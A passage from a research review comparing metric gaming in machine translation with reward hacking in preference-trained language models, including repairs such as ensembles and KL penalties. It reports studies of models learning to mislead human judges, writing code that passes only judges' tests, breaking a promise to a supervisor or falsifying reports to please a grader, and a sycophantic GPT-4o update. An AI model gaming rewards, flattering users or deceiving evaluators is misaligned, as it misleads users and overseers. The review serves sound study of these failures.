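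Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula is better.

The likely cause is that human comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, annotators have compared only the first two, and their votes are evenly split. If the original model gave those two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them 1% each and put 98% on the third response, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

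They also found almost no relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the policy was, once they compared models of the same size. This agrees with the benchmark evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward will work as a training target.

### Longer answers

The most common side effect of these methods is longer output. Stiennon and colleagues' trained models wrote longer summaries than people had, even with a limit of 48 tokens. Adjusting for length lowered labelers' preference for the models' summaries over human ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the largest model. Length explained around a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate human summaries, so most of the improvement was real.

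Without a tight limit, length can grow until it does harm, as it did in summarizers trained on ROUGE-2. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which policies gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) with a reward model fitted to upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, in which the policy learned to write lengthy answers and their quality fell. DPO has the same tendency. Rafailov and colleagues cite work in which responses from DPO-trained models kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving.

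Rafailov and colleagues also checked how well response length predicted implicit reward. The relationship was strongest in the smallest model and under the tightest KL constraints. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Penalizing length changed the curve but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that training exploits.

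### Answers that mislead the judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human feedback could also produce errors that people fail to notice, unlike long answers, which are easy to spot. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure correctness separately from human approval.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Researchers trained it against a reward model fitted to judgments of such arguments, and separately against one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, programming, there were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They had watched students check programs and found that the students mostly wrote two or three simple tests.

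Judges then assessed answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward fitted to the task | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
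| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

On the reading task, the trained models were better at inventing plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong choice. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judges' first test.

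Two checks make other explanations less likely. Judges put in as much effort after the model was trained as before, and slightly more on programming. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the model did become more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed rewards seem to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming reward would have looked excellent in an ordinary meta-evaluation. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and actual correctness. Because the reward predicted human verdicts better than correctness did, training on it taught the model to satisfy the judges.

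Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so judges with longer time limits would presumably have caught more errors. But many of the votes that developers train on also come from users who spend very little time on each comparison. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and both tasks are hard to check, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models or everyday questions.

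Metrics research offers little precedent for the failure that Wen and colleagues found, because its human evaluations usually remained reliable. Crowd workers could tell that summaries from models trained only on ROUGE were unreadable, and anyone could see the problem with the hotel reviews. Exploiting a metric that counts shared word sequences need not make a text look good to readers. A reward model learns from human judgments, so it can also learn the judges' mistakes, and a policy that exploits those mistakes will also do well when people evaluate it. The closest precedent is the bias that WMT's less expert raters showed against good paraphrases, but professional translators could correct that bias. More judgments from the same hurried people would not correct the failure in Wen and colleagues' study.

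### Following the grader

A model can earn high rewards by picking up habits that its grader happens to reward, without representing the grader at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training also makes a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They call this dependence reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what developers want.

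The researchers separated the two by training copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. The team used documents rather than state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

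They applied this to stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then attempt a coding task that it could finish only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of the run | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
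|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap, measured as a difference in log-odds, grew from 0.7 to 4.2. In a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, the gap was also small early in the run and large late in the run.

The same pattern appeared with choices that have no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users or leadership rose across four stages of the run, though the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership. A general improvement in learning from documents would probably have changed those results too.

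Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to favour a known party. It mostly identified that party, though it often failed for the model trained to favour users. They also applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Training that model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come from one training run, and the invented documents about honesty described situations much like the test. The grader was a program that checks code, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. Reward-seeking could arise with either kind of grader, since it depends on what the policy has learned about its grader, but this experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary preference training encourages it.

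BLEU-era systems could not have shown this behaviour. Tuning adjusted a translation system's weights to raise BLEU, but nothing in the system represented BLEU or the fact that its output was being scored. Training it on articles about a new metric might have made it better at translating such articles, but it would not have started writing what that metric rewards. Because it only translated, it also had no opportunity to learn a general strategy of working out what a scorer rewards. Exploits had to develop separately for each metric over many small training steps, whereas a reward-seeking model can change its behaviour as soon as it learns that the grader has changed. Such a model may also behave well in an evaluation because it has learned that evaluations reward good behaviour. Metrics researchers never had to consider that possibility when they asked people to rate a translation.

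## Evidence from competitions and deployed models

In competitions and product launches, developers decide how hard to optimise for a score, as researchers do in an experiment, but they usually want to win. These cases therefore show whether misleading scores cause trouble in practice, including when developers combine several methods and organisers know about the risk. They are weaker evidence about causes, because entrants change many things at once and rarely submit the same system with and without the suspect reward.

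### Tower-70B at WMT in 2024

WMT had too many entries in 2024 for people to rate them all, so the organisers used an automatic ranking to choose which ones to send to human raters (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They scored every system with MetricX, which compares the translation with a reference, and with CometKiwi, which doesn't. They then rescaled each metric's scores to run from 1 for the best of the N systems to N for the worst, and averaged the two. They chose metrics built on different pretrained networks to limit any shared bias.

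Tower-70B, a translation model from the company Unbabel, scored a perfect 1.0 in all 11 language pairs. Human raters gave it the highest average score of any machine in only one, English–Czech. (It also matched GPT-4's average for English–Chinese to one decimal place, but a significance test put GPT-4 ahead.)

| Language pair | Tower-70B | Best machine | Tower's place among machines |
|---|---|---|---|
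| English→Czech | 91.6 | 91.6 | 1st |
| English→Icelandic | 80.2 | 84.3 | 3rd |
| English→Spanish | 88.9 | 93.4 | 5th |
| English→Japanese | 89.7 | 91.1 | 6th |

The official summary is more favorable to Tower, counting it as a winner in eight language pairs. WMT counts every system in the top cluster as a winner, and a cluster is a group of systems that significance tests can't cleanly separate. Japanese is one of the eight, even though Tower placed sixth there. Tower was clearly a strong system, but the automatic ranking overstated its strength.

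The organisers say the likely reason is that Tower used COMET for MBR decoding and they used COMET (specifically CometKiwi, a metric in the same family) in the ranking. That fits tuning experiments in which systems tuned on one metric gained an advantage on others in its family. But under the organisers' formula, a perfect score means that Tower also came first, or very nearly first, on MetricX, which Google developed separately. Either the advantage carried over to MetricX, or Tower was good enough to lead on it anyway. Human ratings of Tower's output without MBR decoding would help to distinguish these explanations, but the competition didn't include such a version.

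### Five scorers in 2025

The organisers broadened the ranking the following year. Kocmi and colleagues combined five scorers from three families:

- two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which scored translations without a reference using a set of prompts called GEMBA-ESA
- two learned metrics that use a reference, MetricX-24 and xCOMET-XL
- one quality-estimation metric, CometKiwi-XL

For each scorer, they converted a system's average score x into

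z = (x − median system's score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

They averaged the five z values and rescaled the result to run from 1 to N, with 1 the best. Using the 25th percentile instead of the worst score keeps one broken system from pushing the other systems' scores close together.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, came first on automatic scores in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only chrF++ because the other scorers are unproven for that language. Tencent announced first place in 30 of 31 pairs in its *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), before the human results were out. People then rated translations in 16 pairs, and Shy had the highest average of any machine in one of them, English–Korean. For English–Japanese it scored 79.9, compared with 85.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.2 for the human translation, and it ranked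 somewhere from 8th to 12th.

Even so, it was an excellent small model. It had the second-highest human score among machines for Russian, Czech and Chinese, ahead of GPT-4.1 in all three. In the constrained track, for open models of up to 20 billion parameters, it was the best entry in ten language pairs. Training on metrics may well have helped, but the ranking gave it too large a lead.

### Why the LLM judges didn't prevent it

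Tencent trained the model with GRPO, using rewards that overlapped heavily with the metrics in the ranking. One reward came from xCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the ranking. Another came from DeepSeek-V3, which was not one of the organisers' two judge models but was given similar prompts, adapted from GEMBA. Tencent had also filtered training data with CometKiwi. Of the five scorers, only MetricX had no obvious counterpart in training.

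Tencent seems to have known that its main rewards were imperfect, because it added two more. One counted how many key terms matched the reference, because xCOMET might miss them. The other penalised repetition, which tended to appear late in reinforcement learning and could make training collapse. These precautions dealt with visible faults, but they wouldn't have stopped the model from learning subtler features that the scorers overrate.

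The organisers had included LLM judges partly to counter the advantage of systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* already warned that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward. For English–Japanese, Command A ranked Shy second among the machine translation systems and GPT-4.1 ranked it third, but human raters placed six of those systems above it. GPT-4.1 scored Shy 4.1 points higher than Cohere's entry, CommandA-WMT, while human raters scored it 2.3 points lower.

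Adding scorers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If five scorers have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in their average is smaller than a single scorer's by a factor of

√((1 + 4ρ) / 5)

Averaging reduces the error to 45% of its original size if the scorers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 92% if ρ = 0.8. Training a model against metrics related to several of the scorers probably raises ρ, because the model learns to write text that those scorers all overrate. A correlation measured on ordinary systems would then make the combined ranking look more reliable than it is.

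The organisers say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the training rewards. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. But Algharb and Wenyiil, both built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, used MBR decoding and quality estimation and still did very well with human raters. Algharb was first outright for English–Chinese and scored almost the same as Gemini for Japanese. Selecting among candidates may distort a system less than reinforcement learning does, as the theory suggests, but these entries differ in too many other ways to test that.

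### The wrong kind of Arabic

For English–Egyptian Arabic, human raters gave the translation system Shy 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the required Egyptian dialect. A fluent and accurate translation into standard Arabic can still fail this task.

The table shows how the different scorers did on this, based on applying the ranking formula to the published scores. The median system is at 0, and higher is better.

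| System | Three learned metrics | Two LLM judges | All five | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 77.0 |
| Command A | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 74.0 |

The learned metrics ranked these five systems in almost the reverse of the human order. The judges came much closer, and on their scores alone Shy would have been eighth. The judges helped here, but three of the five votes came from learned metrics. GPT-4.1 and Command A judged their own translations among others, which may have raised those translations' scores. The judges' scores were still far too high, at about 75 out of 100 for text that people considered nearly worthless.

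CometKiwi made this mistake because it takes no input specifying the target language. But MetricX and xCOMET also rated Shy higher, even though they had a human translation into Egyptian Arabic for comparison. None of the learned metrics enforced the dialect requirement, whether or not anyone had trained against them.

Several systems failed in the same way without doing especially well on the metrics. Human raters gave an online translation service a score of 1.7, and gave the general-purpose models Aya Expanse 8B and Command R7B scores of 2.0 and 3.7. Tencent's list of supported languages includes Arabic but has no separate entry for Egyptian, so its model may have been trained on little of the dialect. A low human score here is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that a system gamed the metrics.

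Cohere's two systems offer a better comparison, because CommandA-WMT is a version of Command A that Cohere tuned for the competition. In Arabic, the tuned version's automatic rank improved from 8.6 to 4.1, while its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Of the five scorers, only GPT-4.1 rated it lower than theום original. People also rated both versions in seven other language pairs and scored the tuned one higher in six, so the tuning generally succeeded. The tuned model may have moved towards standard Arabic because the scorers rated it higher, or because most of the Arabic in its tuning data was standard. Human ratings of the finished systems can't distinguish these explanations.

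### Human judgment of every entry in 2026

The automatic ranking also affected which systems received human ratings. In 2025 the organisers chose the eight highest-ranked constrained systems for each language pair and filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, with the highest-ranked of the rest. The other systems' automatic ranks became their official results. For Egyptian Arabic, this excluded 19 systems from human rating on the basis of scores that favoured the wrong dialect, so it may have excluded a system that translated well into Egyptian Arabic.

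WMT changed this in 2026. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that people would judge all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". WMT (2026) allowed exceptions for obviously broken outliers and, if there were far too many entries, for the worst unconstrained systems. It also dropped the preliminary automatic results, so teams can no longer use them to claim victory before anyone has judged the translations, though WMT doesn't give this as its reason.

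Kanojia and colleagues describe a human evaluation release covering 48 systems in 23 campaigns, with 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors. GPT-5.5 also had a high chrF score but placed eighth with human raters. It helped write the references, which can explain this mismatch without any tuning.

Human judging protects the final ranking, but developers still need automatic scores while they build their systems. Some now use LLM judges. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) says that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluation and that strong frontier models are better judges. Wu and colleagues used LLM judges to pick their entry's translations and told them to ignore the candidates' order and length. LLM judges led the 2026 metrics comparison, so using them is sensible for now, but their lead may shrink if more entrants optimise against them, as happened to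 the COMET family. WMT recommended Tencent's 2025 model as a starting point for new entries and provided a tutorial. Systems built on that model could inherit habits that its rewards encouraged, even if their developers never use those rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reward models have no equivalent of WMT's yearly human evaluation. Outsiders mostly learn about failures in deployed chatbots when users complain or a developer explains what went wrong. OpenAI published one such explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

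OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

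An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

−0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.5w − 0.2

Training favours the honest answer as long as the weight w is below 0.4. Just above that, it starts to favour flattery, although neither signal has changed. Tests at a lower weight wouldn't have given much warning.

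OpenAI's offline evaluations before the launch looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

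The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B tests had much the same weakness as WMT's 2024 ranking, because they resembled the optimisation target. Thumbs ratings and A/B tests both measure how users react to an answer at the time. If people enjoy being agreed with, both will favour a model that agrees too much. In the controlled comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time, but they were judging answers to someone else. ChatGPT users rate answers about their own plans and opinions, so ordinary annotation may underestimate their preference for flattery.

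This is OpenAI's own account, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs signal is a plausible main cause, but the account doesn't prove it. OpenAI said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It also didn't publish the weights or explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. The evidence that the tests failed is much stronger, because OpenAI withdrew a model that had passed them.

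### Tuning to preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks chatbots by users' votes. Since the votes come from people, its ranking can't diverge from human judgment in quite the way that WMT's automatic rankings did. But a developer can still tune a model to the voters' tastes, which may differ from what other users need.

The clearest example came in April 2025, when Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and did not release. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. The released version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard (Wiggers, 2025, *Meta's Vanilla Maverick AI Model Ranks Below Rivals on a Popular Chat Benchmark*).

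The two versions share a name and presumably most of their training, so the gap is strong evidence that tuning can move a model a long way on this leaderboard. It is weaker evidence about whether the experimental version was worse, because voters preferred its answers and Meta didn't publish a comparison of the two versions' accuracy. Some of the gain was real if the tuning improved the model's explanations as well as its charm.

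Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions on the Arena and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Publishing only the best result can inflate a score even without any tuning. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove that inflation, but not an advantage gained by tuning to voters' tastes.

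They also tested the effect of training on Arena data. As the share of such data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts and scored by an LLM judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve. This is cleaner evidence than the Llama 4 episode because the researchers controlled the training mix. It doesn't prove that the gain was empty, since a model that handles Arena users' questions better may be more useful to people with similar questions. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.)

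Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether voters prefer better answers or just more appealing ones. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' reading test, training on a reward fitted to Arena votes raised human approval but hardly changed accuracy. That result would have counted as progress on the Arena.

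## Trials of repairs in both fields

The best evidence on repairing a scorer comes from machine translation, where people judged the results when researchers combined several metrics or added checks for known faults. Researchers have tried similar repairs on reward models, but mostly used another reward model or an LLM to judge the results. In both fields, most repairs make a scorer harder to game but don't stop the gaming entirely.

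### Combining scorers

If different metrics overrate different translations, a combination of them should be harder to exploit than any single one. Kovacs and colleagues tested this with MBR decoding, where selecting with one metric had been no better overall than greedy decoding. They ranked the 128 candidate translations of each sentence by each metric and kept the candidate with the best average rank. Raters then marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, with the same person rating every version of a segment.

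The best combination included learned metrics such as MetricX and COMET and string-matching metrics such as BLEU and chrF. Its translations had a significantly lower error penalty than greedy decoding overall, and they were the best in every language pair except English–Hindi. In one Chinese sentence, a seller hadn't shipped an item yet but could do so that afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL produced a translation in which the item was out of stock. Two other metrics scored that translation lower, and selecting with all the metrics combined produced one with no accuracy errors.

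The gain was uneven. For English–German, the penalty fell from 3.59 to 2.88 on speech transcripts but rose from 1.95 to 2.16 on news. These subsets are small and each translation had only one rater, so either difference could be noise.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They then tried three ways of combining the five rewards: the mean, the lowest reward, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In their best-of-n experiments, λ = 0.5 worked best.

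| Response | Five rewards | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 4.0 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The answer that one model overrates scores higher than the good answer under the mean, but not under the two more cautious rules. The answer that every model overrates scores highest under all three rules.

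Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. With best-of-n, averaging the reward models' scores led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules didn't, even with 12,500 samples. The combinations raised final quality by up to about 75% over the average single reward model, though that percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty.

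Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding*, using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would share too many errors, so they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were all about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

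Combining reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining reward models that differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, as scored by a larger reward model, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a combination that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with a combination from different pretraining runs.

The policy still learned to exploit errors that all five reward models in the ensemble shared. About 8% of the responses in the chatbot preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the trained policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same comparisons can extrapolate in the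 same wrong direction when a policy's outputs no longer resemble those comparisons.

This fits a proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026). If the reward models' errors are unbiased, training against a large enough combination of them approaches the result of training against the true reward, but the gaming persists with any number of models if they share errors.

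The Bradley–Terry loss lets each reward model add its own constant to all its rewards for a prompt, so the lowest or median reward across models may depend on those constants and not on quality. Eisenstein's team addressed this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. The translation study avoided the problem by using ranks, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. Developers could also average ranks for best-of-n without retraining the models, though they would lose information about how far apart the responses are.

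Pretraining several models separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three output layers on one shared network and reached about the same quality as three full reward models, as measured by a larger reward model. But output layers on the same network seem likely to share even more faults than fine-tuned copies.

### Patching known faults

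Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Mending the Holes*, 2026) wanted to train translation models for languages with few human translations, so they needed a reward that didn't use references. They chose the quality-estimation mode of MetricX-24, and their policies soon exploited it. A model with half a billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference. Other policies repeated or paraphrased the source, padded their translations or wrote in the wrong language.

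The researchers' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward:

- if the translation is in the wrong language, r = −25
- otherwise, r = MetricX score + 20 × F

The MetricX score runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A program pairs words whose vectors are similar, then calculates

P = pairs / words in the translation

R = pairs / words in the source

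F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a source has ten words, and nine of them have a match in a faithful ten-word translation, which gives an F of 0.9. If the policy pads the translation to 20 words without adding matches, P drops to 0.45 and F to 0.6. Even if MetricX scores the padded version higher, at −2 compared with −3, the padded version's total reward is 10 and the faithful one's is 15.

The word check created a new fault by encouraging translations that mixed two languages, since words copied from the source match perfectly. The language identifier often missed these translations, so Liu and colleagues added a program that masks passages in another language before the other checks run.

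The table shows the effect of each check in training LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns cover translation out of seven main languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, and in the xCOMET column, any translation in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
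| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word check | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check fixed the most obvious fault, but the policy could still pad its output. The resulting model scored worse than the original on spBLEU but best of all on xCOMET, so a developer who relied on xCOMET would have seen no need for the word check.

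People compared the fully patched model with the original LLaMAX. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the patched model's translation 42% of the time and the original's 24%, and the rest were ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These results support the method as a whole, but people didn't judge the partly patched versions, so the evidence for each separate check comes from automatic measurements. Human judgment is hardly necessary, though, to confirm that a drop from 92% to 4% in wrong-language output is an improvement. Professional translators had also approved of the results when He, Wang and colleagues filtered out translations with the wrong language or an implausible length.

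Patches are harder to design for chatbots. A program can detect an answer in the wrong language, but it can't easily determine how long an answer should be or whether a list would help. Rafailov and colleagues penalised length in Direct Preference Optimization, but overoptimization continued.

### Limiting optimization

A KL penalty leaves the scorer's errors in place and limits how much the policy can gain from them. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

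π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the original model. If the scorer overrates a response by 1 point, the error multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by e^(1/β). That is 2.7 when β is 1, 148 when β is 0.2 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this formula to show that the damage from reward errors can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. But a strong penalty suppresses deserved gains by the same factor, which is why it costs quality.

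The trial by Coste and colleagues shows this trade-off. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which made the policy noticeably worse. With a cautious combination of five models, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the policy's performance. A small penalty therefore seems to work best alongside a better scorer.

On the metric side, Liu's team also trained with a penalty, weighted at 0.01, but the policy trained on MetricX alone still answered in the wrong language 92% of the time. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because the reward scales and training algorithms differ. The result still shows that a penalty can fail, and in theory even a strong one can fail if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors.

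In Gao and colleagues' experiments, early stopping had much the same effect as a KL penalty. Human judgments support limiting optimization in general, since Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred summaries from lightly trained policies to those from heavily trained ones. But developers can't find the peak in quality from the reward alone, so it is hard to know when to stop.

In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization fell well short. Best-of-n is therefore attractive to developers who want to keep a model close to the original, though the finding concerns reward rather than true quality.

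### Retraining on fresh labels

Scorers can lose accuracy as a policy moves away from their training data. Meta and Anthropic both collected new comparisons to counter this. Wolf and colleagues' simulation supports the practice but shows diminishing returns.

Metric researchers have rarely trained their metrics on outputs optimized against those metrics. Kovacs and colleagues propose having people rate translations chosen by MBR decoding, then training a metric on those ratings. They didn't test the idea. They expect it to be slow and expensive, and the new metric might work only for the translation model and selection metric that produced its training data. A reward model has the same limitation, but this matters less if it is used only to train the next version of one policy.

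Training on new data doesn't always fix a known weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET to notice wrong numbers, but this did not eliminate the problem. New labels also can't correct a mistake that annotators keep making, such as approving the convincing wrong answers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study.

### Measuring with a scorer kept out of training

Using one scorer for training and another for measurement should show whether the other repairs worked, though it doesn't itself improve the policy. Anthropic tried this in 2022 by fitting two reward models to separate halves of its preference data, as Eisenstein and colleagues describe. Both models' scores rose as the policy was trained against one of them, but a gap opened between the scores as the policy moved further from its starting point. The two reward models shared the same pretraining, so the gap may have understated how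 much the policy was gaming the one it was trained against.

Eisenstein's team evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the scorers used in training, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. Even a separate scorer can therefore be too closely related to the training target.

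Pombal and colleagues studied the same problem in WMT's 2024 results, where Tower-70B had used COMET to choose its translations. They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric agreed with human judgments when comparing Tower with other systems.

| Metric | Tower against all systems | Tower against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used by Tower) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
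| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Switching to a different metric didn't help. MetricX and xCOMET were no better than the metric that Tower had optimized, and chrF, the least closely related of the four, was far less accurate. A useful check has to be both independent and accurate, and none of these metrics was clearly both.

They also tried to correct COMET's inflated scores. They trained a program to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET hadn't selected, and then replaced Tower's COMET scores with the predictions. Agreement with people stayed at 0.828 for all systems and rose only from 0.678 to 0.685 for the strongest systems.

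Human judges may share the mistakes that a reward model learned from its annotators, so the safest check is a judge with more time or expertise than those annotators had.

### Rubrics and checkable rewards

Developers can also replace the single general score with a rubric or with a checkable reward, where a program tests whether the output meets a requirement.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* includes a rubric-based judge for translation, TransRubric, which lists each error with its type and severity before giving a score out of 100. The rubric made little difference on WMT's 2026 test data. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric had a segment-level correlation with human ratings of 0.744, compared with 0.736 for an official entry that used the same model without this rubric. At system level, TransRubric was slightly behind, at 0.920 against 0.924.

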